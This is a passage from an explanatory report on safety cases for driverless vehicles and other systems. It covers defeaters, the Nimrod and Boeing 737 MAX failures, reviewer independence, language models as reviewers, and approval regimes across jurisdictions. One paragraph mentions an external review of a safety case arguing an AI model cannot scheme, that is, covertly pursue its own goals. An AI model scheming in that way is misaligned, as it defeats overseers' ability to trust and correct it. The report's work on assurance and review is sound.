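5. It justifies the design decisions at each level.
6. It looks for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces, such as a camera feed that the controller and its monitor share.
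7. It deals with operation outside the context. The system must recognise the boundary, cross it safely in both directions and have a way of keeping risk to a minimum on the other side.
8. It plans, justifies and carries out verification. York revised this stage in July 2026.

The team ends each stage by writing the matching part of the argument, and a discovery at one stage can require the team to return to an earlier one. Black squares on the diagram, called assurance claim points, mark places that need a separate argument for confidence. For example, the main argument might be that the taxis handle every hazard on the list, and the separate argument would give reasons to believe that the list is complete.

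Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to pre-deployment work on single systems, and they assume an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. A team could therefore complete all eight stages carefully using a weak acceptance criterion.

UL 4600, the American standard on safety cases for fully automated vehicles, sets criteria for judging a case and leaves the process to the developer. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, a case must address topics including risk analysis, testing, the reliability of software tools, data integrity, and interaction with people who aren't driving. Each topic has a list of prompts, which Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes as ranging from mandatory to recommended. The case also needs a hazard log. The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

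The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers everything that materially affects the vehicle's safety, which may include roadside equipment and maintenance. It leaves out the performance of a supervising driver and most of the detail of information security. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the prompts. A developer that has worked through every prompt has shown that it considered a long list of known problems, but it may still have missed one specific to its vehicle.

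### Defeaters and residual doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater suggests that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Someone reviewing the night-time branch of the taxi case might raise these:

- G1 allows speeds of up to 40 mph, at which a taxi needs about 54 metres to stop. It would therefore hit a stationary pedestrian whom it detected only 40 metres away. This rebuts G6.
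- On a wet road where the brakes manage 3 m/s², a taxi needs about 50 metres to stop even from 34 mph. This also rebuts G6.
- Only 300 of the 30,000 test encounters took place on unlit streets. No misses in 300 shows, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below one in 100, which is a hundred times weaker than G5. This undercuts the evidence for G5 on those streets.
- Someone may step out from behind a van ten metres ahead, where neither G5 nor G6 applies. This undercuts the step from those two claims to G3.

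The company can close the first two defeaters by changing how the taxis drive. The taxis can stop within 40 metres at 33 mph on a dry road and at 29 mph on a wet one. The company would then have to rewrite G1 with the lower limits. For the unlit streets, it could either gather more evidence by collecting thousands more encounters there or narrow the claim by keeping the taxis off those streets at night. Some defeaters turn out to be mistaken, and the team closes those by recording why.

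The parked van is harder to deal with, because even if the taxis slow down beside parked vehicles, at any useful speed somebody could still step out too close for the taxi to stop. The company has to accept this residual doubt openly if it wants to operate at all. A proper record would estimate how often such a crash will happen, explain why further precautions aren't reasonably practicable, name the manager who accepted the risk, and give a date for reviewing it.

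Specialists disagree about whether closing a defeater should increase confidence in an argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that, on one view, closing it only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. On another view, an argument that has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. Some researchers therefore report a score such as "3 out of 4 defeaters resolved". A team can inflate this score by adding trivial defeaters. If it adds 96 and closes them all, the score rises to 99 out of 100, but the danger from the parked van is unchanged.

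Engineers have few real safety cases to learn from because companies usually keep them confidential. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of papers published between 2004 and 2024. The search produced only six safety arguments with defeaters, from ten papers, even including the researchers' own arguments about small drones.

### The Nimrod Review

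On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), written by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Nimrod Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the case failed. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. The fatal one, Hazard H73, was both open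 and unclassified. A Ministry of Defence team then classed it as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini's result shows that such a record proves little about the next 30 years. The Nimrod's record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

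The wider criticism is that a document written to persuade people that a system is safe will hide the reasons why it might not be. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". Outside consultants wrote many of them without examining the aircraft, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and he warned that GSN can make matters worse because the whole diagram starts from a claim that the system is safe and people find large diagrams reassuring.

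Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", and the Review found that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the services write them with the help of the crews and engineers who use the equipment. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Review's list of shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

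Involving crews and engineers would have brought in people who knew about the leaks, but it would not have removed the wish to keep the aircraft flying. Somebody therefore also needs the job of arguing against the safety case.

### Arguing the other side

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts the criticism and describes writing a safety case as "an example of motivated reasoning". It proposes letting developers make the strongest case they can and pairing that case with a systematic search for defeaters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, expects a better process to help more than new notations or software. A team that looks for possible safety problems while designing the system can act on what it finds, but if it writes the case afterwards, it will mostly be defending decisions that are hard to reverse.

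Bloomfield and Rushby propose in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that developers document their search for defeaters as carefully as they document hazards. They also describe the counter-case, a full assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The taxi company could give a separate team the same data and two weeks to argue that the taxis are not acceptably safe. The company would have some reason for confidence if the team could only imagine an unlikely series of failures, but it would have more work to do if the team presented the 300 encounters on unlit streets.

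Outsiders can do the same. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. The reviewers marked their defeaters on a diagram of the case. They recommend that a review team first agree on the relevant standards. Each member should then read the case alone, because people who discuss it first tend to converge on the same doubts. The team should divide up tasks, such as checking the cited literature, only after that.

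#### Putting a number on confidence

Another reply is to make confidence explicit, so that a reader can see where the case is weak. Some researchers would give each piece of evidence a probability and calculate how much confidence the top claim deserves. But the result depends heavily on how the doubts are related. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. If all 20 depend on the same simulator, so that they are true or false together, the chance is 95%. Few assessors could say precisely where their own case lies between these figures.

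Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners recruited from their own professional networks. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, aircraft, defence and rail. Two analysts coded the transcripts separately and then discussed their disagreements. All 19 had used some kind of review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and nine checklists. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, though only two of the 19 had applied one to a real system.

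Their objections were mostly practical. Several didn't know where the input numbers would come from, or what decisions a score of 0.82 would justify. One method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the diagram and three for each claim above it, so a large industrial case with 500 elements could require 1,500 to 2,000 judgements. A more basic problem is that when two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce the worked examples in published methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results.

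Interviewees had a much better opinion of defeaters. One interviewee's company had written a safety case for each release of its product, and the first time it looked for defeaters it found about 25 problems it hadn't noticed before, around 12 of which were difficult to fix. Others complained that they never knew when to stop looking. Some worried that a reader unfamiliar with the method would see the closed defeaters in a finished case and think less of the system, which would give a company a reason to delete those defeaters.

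These interviews show what experienced people do and trust, but not whether their practices make accidents less likely. Only six of the 19 interviewees mentioned using confidence assessments to support a decision to deploy a system. The paper *Safety Cases* asks which needs safety cases are supposed to meet and what research could show that they do. Until somebody answers those questions, the evidence for safety cases will be mostly expert opinion and anecdotes like the one about the 25 problems.

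### Language models as reviewers

Review takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI. Yu and colleagues had four language models review four published assurance cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of a self-driving system. The models followed the GSN standard's four steps, checking that the argument is understandable, the diagram follows the rules, the wording is complete and clear, and the argument withstands criticism. Using three prompt styles and running each combination five times produced 960 reviews. One assessor rated them all from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were.

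DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and an example. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 without either. Even with the better prompt, DeepSeek-R1's criticisms of the arguments scored only 3 for usefulness. The models also made some simple mistakes. For example, two goals in the pump's safety case had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had any support, although one did. When the models graded the safety cases, they agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance.

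All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now. The experiment's design would be a problem even with newer models, because no human reviewers did the same task for comparison and nobody knew how many faults each case contained. A better test would plant 20 known faults in a case and count how many the people and the models found, separately and together.

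Also automating the grading doesn't avoid this problem. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) builds on an earlier study in which two safety experts seldom agreed on the quality of defeaters written by a language model. It replaces the experts with a trained classifier, which scored defeaters more consistently on cases for adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. But a consistent classifier can still give a low score to the only defeater that matters.

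Language models currently seem most useful for suggesting doubts about a safety case, since a person can quickly discard a silly suggestion and a good one may be valuable. Relying on a model's approval is riskier, especially if the company used the same model to write the case. The model may then miss the same flaws in review that it missed in writing, just as a run-time monitor that uses the main system's cameras can miss whatever those cameras miss.

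### Degrees of independence

An internal reviewer knows the system well and can see almost everything, but works for the company that wants to launch it. It helps if the reviewer reports to someone other than the manager responsible for the launch date. A paid outside assessor is more independent, though the company still chooses the assessor, decides what to show it and can hire a more lenient one next time. Reviews can also fail for reasons other than who pays. QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not the manufacturer, but signed without reading the reports.

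An accredited body has shown a national accreditation organisation that it is competent and impartial, and it can lose its accreditation. However, it is usually still paid by the company whose product it assesses. A public authority doesn't have to compete for the company's business, and it can demand documents and refuse permission, but it usually has too few specialists who understand the newest systems. Assessors may also be legally liable for careless work, which gives them another reason to review the reports carefully.

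"Independent" can therefore mean less than readers expect. Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, wrote in an unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the independent assessor didn't have to come from outside the company. The assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable, while experts in the development team judged its technical substance. The company didn't have to show the case to anyone else, and the assessment report gave only the degree of conformity. UL announced in 2022 that the second edition revised the requirements on external and independent assessment. Anyone who relies on a claim of conformity should still ask who the assessor was and what they assessed.

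#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Authorities often deal with the shortage of specialists by delegating. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. This can miss dangerous flaws, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on two flights false readings caused it to force the nose down repeatedly. The planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

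Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in such roles said they had perceived undue pressure.

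Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

In safety-case terms, the simulator test was a defeater for the assumption of a four-second response. The people who could refuse approval did not see the two together. Drawing the argument in GSN would not have helped if Boeing had left the defeater off the diagram.

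Delegation has an advantage because a manufacturer's engineers usually understand the design better than anyone else, and the FAA had relied on them for decades while air travel became much safer. A reasonable lesson is that the authority should itself review new functions and any assumption about how people will respond, and should protect delegates who report bad news. Most of a self-driving taxi's functions are new, so delegated review would justify much less confidence in them than in a familiar type of brake.

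### What a reviewer must be able to see, test and publish

Suppose the taxi company hires an assessor, shows it the finished diagram and lets it publish one sentence of approval. The assessor may be completely honest, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it looked at the unlit streets. A reviewer of the fleet's safety case would need to be able to:

- See the whole case, including open hazards, closed defeaters and the residual doubts that managers have accepted.
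- See the raw results behind each piece of evidence, with failed tests and discarded data, and a list of everything that has changed since the last review.
- Talk privately to engineers, remote operators and the people who maintain the taxis.
- Test the exact software version that the company will release, on scenarios that the reviewer chooses and the company hasn't seen.
- Measure important assumptions directly, including the braking figure in A2.
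- Publish the top claim, its conditions, the acceptance criteria, the remaining doubts and any disagreement among the reviewers.
- State who chose and paid for the review, and what the reviewers asked for but didn't get.
- Report a serious danger straight to the authority without the company's permission.

The company can fairly ask to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The published report should mark each removal, and the company should have no power to change the conclusions. If the company insists on withholding something a conclusion depends on, the reviewer should withdraw that conclusion or narrow it to what the remaining evidence supports.

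## Obtaining permission to put driverless vehicles on the road

A company with a finished safety case still needs legal permission to carry passengers, and countries differ over who decides whether its vehicle complies with the rules. Europe and Japan use type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle's design before sale. The United States uses self-certification, where the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies and federal officials can check afterwards.

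CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that manufacturers feared countries with different rules would block vehicles developed for other markets. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules to reduce that risk. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has the same technical basis, but each country has to write it into its own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a country can do so under either type approval or self-certification.

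### What the authority examines

Suppose the company that runs the example fleet applies for approval under Regulation 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies whether or not the automated driving system (ADS) needs a person ready to take over, and requires the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The authority has to judge the company and its safety case as well as the vehicle, since there is no single driving test to pass. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting of the rules told the UN forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

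#### The company and its tests

The authority audits the company's safety management system, meaning its processes for finding, controlling and reviewing risk over the product's life. If a supplier changes the coating on a camera lens, for example, someone at the taxi company should find out, decide whether the old perception tests still apply and be able to keep the cars off the road. An auditor could ask how the company handled the last such change.

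The draft guidance on this audit is less demanding in places. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, lists what the authority should find in the company's safety policy, including principles, organisational structure and evidence of commitment to safety. One proposal would delete the expectation that the company develop staff competence through structured training and focus on whether training plans exist. An auditor who followed that wording could easily repeat the mistake Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases, of checking process more than substance.

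The authority also assesses the company's test environments. The company has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible for its intended use. Some requirements also cover the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. Under guidance proposed by the European Commission, tests with users should include people like those who will ride in or take over the vehicle, not only engineers. The proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, also mention an international standard for the competence and impartiality of laboratories, but do not require accreditation under it.

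#### The safety case and the authority's own tests

The safety case describes the system, explains its safety concept and sets out claims, arguments and evidence. An independent reviewer must also examine the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, commented on the draft of GTR 26. It complained that the text did not specify whether this reviewer had to come from outside the company, and it wanted internal reviewers to qualify if they were organisationally separate.

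The authority then checks whether the company has considered enough situations. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, the authority can look at the operating environment, the skills the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of these alone can robustly document coverage. For example, the taxi company might have tested every type of junction in the city but have no results for a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

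The authority can also run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track or on the road. It can choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case, with conditions inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its edge or outside it. Since the taxis aren't designed to work in fog, a useful test would be to let fog build up halfway through a journey and see whether the taxi detects it and stops safely.

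A crash during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests need not end the application. SAE proposed guidance that would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any such crash. If the automated driving system (ADS) contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how the final version addresses that cause.

In September 2026, the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation 185, including requirements with no specific assessment and assessments with no corresponding requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It asked whether the countries should keep, align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. Until they decide, two authorities could check different things when reviewing the same safety case.

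#### What the vehicle records and the company reports

An approved vehicle needs a data storage system that records what the ADS was doing around safety-related events. Under the draft guidance, investigators could retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, without the manufacturer's private tools. The vehicle's display should also show when someone switched the ADS on or off, with some limits on access to exact times for data protection. This information could be very important to someone the police accuse of speeding while the car was driving itself.

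The manufacturer has to keep monitoring the vehicles after approval, report serious events to the authorities and file periodic reports. The Alliance objected to two of the draft triggers for reporting. One was an injury that needs medical attention, which it said could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. The other was a crash after which the vehicle is towed. The second objection is stronger, since Jang found that counting every tow made driverless vehicles appear to have far too many serious backing crashes. A wide trigger is still safer at first, because the authority can ignore trivial reports, whereas a narrow trigger may exclude events it needs to learn from.

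### Rules that need judgement

The Alliance supported adopting GTR 26 but doubted that an authority could apply several of its requirements objectively. It argued that nobody can yet measure the level of a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers also have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many are enough, which the Alliance argued creates an "infinite test space".

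These complaints are fair, because a company needs to know roughly what will satisfy the authority before it spends years on a design. But if the guidance set a fixed list of tests, engineers could again tune the taxis to the list. It could instead include worked examples of good and bad safety cases, which would show applicants what authorities expect without telling them exactly which gaps and speeds to prepare for.

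The Alliance also objected to a requirement that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". Even a well-designed taxi could hit someone who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead. Whether the taxi caused the collision depends on whether it should have been going more slowly beside parked vehicles. An authority that counted every unavoidable collision against the ADS could never approve a taxi. The wording works if "cause" means that the ADS drove worse than it should have, but then the authority needs a standard of good driving. The Alliance would prefer the authority to ask whether the system presents an unreasonable risk.

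The Alliance's most serious objection was that no jurisdiction could yet assess safety cases at the depth GTR 26 contemplates. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff showed that lack of expertise is a real problem, although the Alliance's members also have an interest in avoiding prior review. Newer designs may make the problem worse. In October 2026, Japan proposed work on "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. An authority can't examine the decision rule separately in such a system, and engineers may struggle to reproduce a mistake or find its cause.

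### Approvals that cross borders

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 international agreement. If Germany approves the taxis under the regulation, Japan and the other countries that apply it have to recognise the approval. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on an authority's competence also covered authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The UK representative replied that they covered only the authority granting the approval. The Japanese authority would therefore depend on its German counterpart having read the safety case properly.

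This avoids a lot of duplicated work and lets countries with few specialists benefit from the expertise of others. It also lets a manufacturer choose where to apply. The choice matters little for a headlamp, because any competent laboratory should measure the same brightness. But two authorities could reasonably disagree about a safety case, and a manufacturer that expects one to object can apply to the other.

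The countries have set up workshops, led by Canada, France and Japan, to compare how authorities apply the rules. The workshops can run until November 2028. They could do a lot of good by giving several authorities the same safety case and comparing their objections. If one authority found eight serious faults and another found none, the countries would know that they were recognising each other's approvals despite applying different standards.

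Splitting an approval between organisations creates a similar difficulty. Many driverless taxis combine one company's car with another's driving system. The UK and its vehicle certification agency have considered letting authorities approve an ADS separately, as they already do with tyres. The supplier would avoid a new assessment for every model of car, but it might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Some tests would still have to involve the whole vehicle, because an ADS that is safe in a car that brakes at 4 m/s² may be unsafe in one that brakes at only 3 m/s².

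Even where a country recognises the approval of a vehicle's design, its traffic law normally decides whether the vehicle may carry passengers without a driver on board. The taxis could therefore have a valid approval in some countries where operating them without a driver is illegal.

#### No recognition under the 1998 agreement

GTR 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of the text, and must give written notice if it decides it can't.

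The 1998 agreement doesn't provide for mutual recognition. An American manufacturer that complied fully with GTR 26 would still need type approval to sell its taxis in Germany. The Alliance would like some reciprocity, perhaps based on voluntary standards or the US government's new-car rating programme. European authorities would probably want to know who had read the safety case before agreeing.

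#### When Regulation 185 takes effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that has objected. A country that agrees to the regulation can also give notice that it will not start applying it on that date.

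The UN forum had a draft of the official guidance on the UN rules in November 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*) but can't adopt it before March 2027, so the first applicants may prepare their safety cases using draft guidance. A second phase of work on the rules, including end-to-end systems and remote assistance, is due to produce proposals by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

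### Who reads the case in each system

The table compares the main systems. "Reads" means examining the safety case, or similar evidence, before the vehicles go into service.

| System | Who reads the case | Who can refuse | What the public normally sees | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The authority granting approval, or technical experts it appoints | That authority | The approval, but not the full safety case | Due in force at the end of January 2027 |
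| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national type-approval authority | That authority | The approval, but not the full safety case | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Officials acting for the Secretary of State | The Secretary of State | A register of authorisations and yearly reports on safety | Full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), from a description in the application | The DMV | Permit holders and crash reports | New rules since April 2026 |
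| China | The industry ministry and its technical experts | The ministry | A list of approved models | New rules due in July 2027 |
| US federal law | Usually nobody | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Crash reports, recalls and requests for exemptions | Self-certification |

#### The European Union

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they resemble the UN's. A national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses the safety concept and runs tests. The manufacturer then reports on how the vehicles perform in use. The JRC (2025) has published guidance to help national authorities apply the rules consistently. The guidance first appeared in 2024 and has since had two additions, the second of which covers the authority's own tests and the operational design domain (ODD).

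According to kvynlim in *EU ADS Type Approval*, the original rules applied within limits for small production runs. These limits suited trials of shuttles and taxis better than mass-market cars. A 2026 amendment clarified that safety management must cover the manufacturer's arrangements with other organisations that help to develop, build or deploy the system. For the example fleet, these would include arrangements with a separate firm whose staff help stranded taxis remotely.

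Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its own approval system soon. Member states still control whether and where fully automated vehicles may operate on their roads, so a taxi company needs local permission as well as approval of its vehicle.

#### The United Kingdom

The Secretary of State's authorisation under the 2024 Act is a separate decision from approval of the vehicle's design. An approval under Regulation 185 could supply much of the evidence, but the Secretary of State would still have to be satisfied that the vehicle can cope with British roads and traffic law. Unlike ordinary type approval, authorisation also triggers the immunity for users.

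The Act makes it an offence for the company responsible for an authorised vehicle to give the minister false safety information or to withhold relevant information. This partly addresses the problem of relying on the company's evidence. In the Boeing case, a criminal penalty might have given someone a stronger reason to pass on the simulator result. Such a penalty would help less with a fault the company never looked for.

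The minister must also keep a public register of authorisations and report each year on how authorised vehicles perform. The public would learn what each vehicle is permitted to do and something about the overall safety record, but would not necessarily see the argument that persuaded the minister. In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Parliament provided a separate permit scheme for taxi and bus services like these pilots.

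#### California

California's DMV issues permits in three phases: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under the April 2026 rules, an applicant must describe its safety case. It must also complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, before moving to the next phase.

These distances can expose a bad system but can't show that a system is safer than a human driver. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a fleet of cars is ten times as dangerous. The fleet would have a 61% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Over 500,000 miles, the chance would fall below 1%. A company that completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash can claim, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below one per 17,000 miles. The DMV therefore has to depend mostly on the safety case and other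 evidence, and use the mileage as a basic check.

A description may also leave out what a reviewer most needs. The taxi company could accurately describe its 30,000 night-time encounters without mentioning that only 300 took place on unlit streets. A DMV official could find this gap in the raw results, but an official given only a summary would have to think to ask for them.

A company needs the DMV's continuing permission to operate driverless vehicles, so the DMV can quickly stop it from doing so. On 2 October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

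#### China

China's industry ministry must approve a vehicle model before a manufacturer can sell it. In December 2025, it conditionally approved two models that can drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. The approvals themselves specify the operational design domain (ODD), limiting one model to driving itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other to driving itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

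China's national rules, due in July 2027, will set common requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the rules were based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions. A company that prepares a safety case for Regulation 185 should be able to reuse much of it in China, but it can't assume that the ministry will accept the safety case, because the two systems have no mutual recognition and China is adding its own requirements.

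### Permission under US federal law

US federal law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but none sets a general test of how well an ADS drives. NHTSA can demand information, investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not approve ordinary vehicles before sale.

Federal scrutiny before deployment depends more on a vehicle's physical design than on how much is known about its driving. A company needs no federal approval for the software when it installs an automated driving system in a conventional car that meets every standard. If it removes the steering wheel and brake pedal, it may need an exemption, because some standards assume that a human driver will use those controls.

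The Alliance defends self-certification on legal grounds. Federal standards must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to determine for themselves whether their vehicles comply. A safety case is an argument that someone has to judge, so it fits badly into such a standard. The Alliance also says that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to approve safety cases before deployment. It suggests requiring the documents through a separate regulation and letting the agency audit them while focusing mainly on vehicles already on the road.

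Audits would be cheaper than approving every system, and NHTSA could concentrate on the companies that worried it most. But if the audit comes after deployment, the public is at risk before anyone outside the company has read its safety argument. That risk is easier to accept for a small update to a fleet that has driven millions of miles safely than for a new company's first driverless car.

#### Zoox and the Cybercab

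Zoox, an Amazon company, builds a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox originally certified the vehicle itself, and NHTSA investigated whether that certification was valid. In August 2025, the agency closed the investigation and granted an exemption for demonstrations, and Zoox agreed to remove or cover statements that the vehicles met all the federal standards. With its 2026 exemption, Zoox again relied on permission rather than its own certification.

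Under the general exemption procedure, a manufacturer can ask to produce up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Before granting an exemption, NHTSA has to publish the request, invite comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest. The public can therefore see and challenge part of the company's reasoning, which it can't do when a manufacturer certifies an ordinary car. The review still concentrates on the standards that the vehicle doesn't meet, and evidence that passengers are safe without a mirror doesn't show that the software will detect a cyclist.

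Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, has also come under investigation. An investigation can uncover serious problems and lead to a recall. But under self-certification, a vehicle can normally stay in use while the agency gathers evidence against it, whereas an applicant has to wait until it has proved its case.

#### What Congress may change

NHTSA has so far preferred voluntary schemes. In January 2025, its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a national programme under which companies could submit automated vehicles for evaluation and oversight. In July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027. Companies that expect to do well are the most likely to volunteer, so voluntary review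 may provide the least information about the companies whose vehicles most need checking.

H.R. 7390, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to have a safety case for an automated driving system. It would also limit states' power to regulate these systems. Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that a taxi company shouldn't have to redesign its software for each state. There is currently no federal standard for automated driving, so states such as California have considerable freedom to set their own conditions.

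Critics of the bill object that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Writing one could still improve a design, and NHTSA could ask for it after a crash. But the Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, and nobody scrutinised it properly. If Congress stopped states from reviewing safety cases but did not require NHTSA to read them, a company could meet the federal requirement with a document that no official had read. It would be better to limit state rules only for systems whose safety cases NHTSA had reviewed.

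The Alliance fears that if manufacturers submit the documents, trade secrets will leak and injured people's lawyers will use candid internal analyses against the companies. Engineers who expect this may write down fewer doubts, which would make the safety case worse. The Alliance suggests publishing redacted versions where appropriate. Congress could protect genuine secrets this way and still require each company to publish its main claim, the conditions attached to it and the remaining risks.

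The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed H.R. 7390 or a successor by then, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

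## Obtaining approval for aircraft, medical devices, machinery and weapons

Fields differ in how they decide how much assurance to demand. A company that wants to run driverless taxis has to argue about how much evidence is enough, while a European drone operator can look much of this up in tables that list the required evidence by the size of the drone and the number of people beneath it. US medical regulators can approve changes to a device before its manufacturer makes them, EU product law gives legal weight to published standards, and armed forces review their own weapons.

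### From a drone's risk to the evidence it needs

Some drone flights are too risky for the simple rules that cover hobbyists but not risky enough to need the full certification an airliner does. Operators in Europe can apply for permission to make these flights by carrying out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) describes the method as applicable to all levels of automation, but excludes drones that carry people or weapons.

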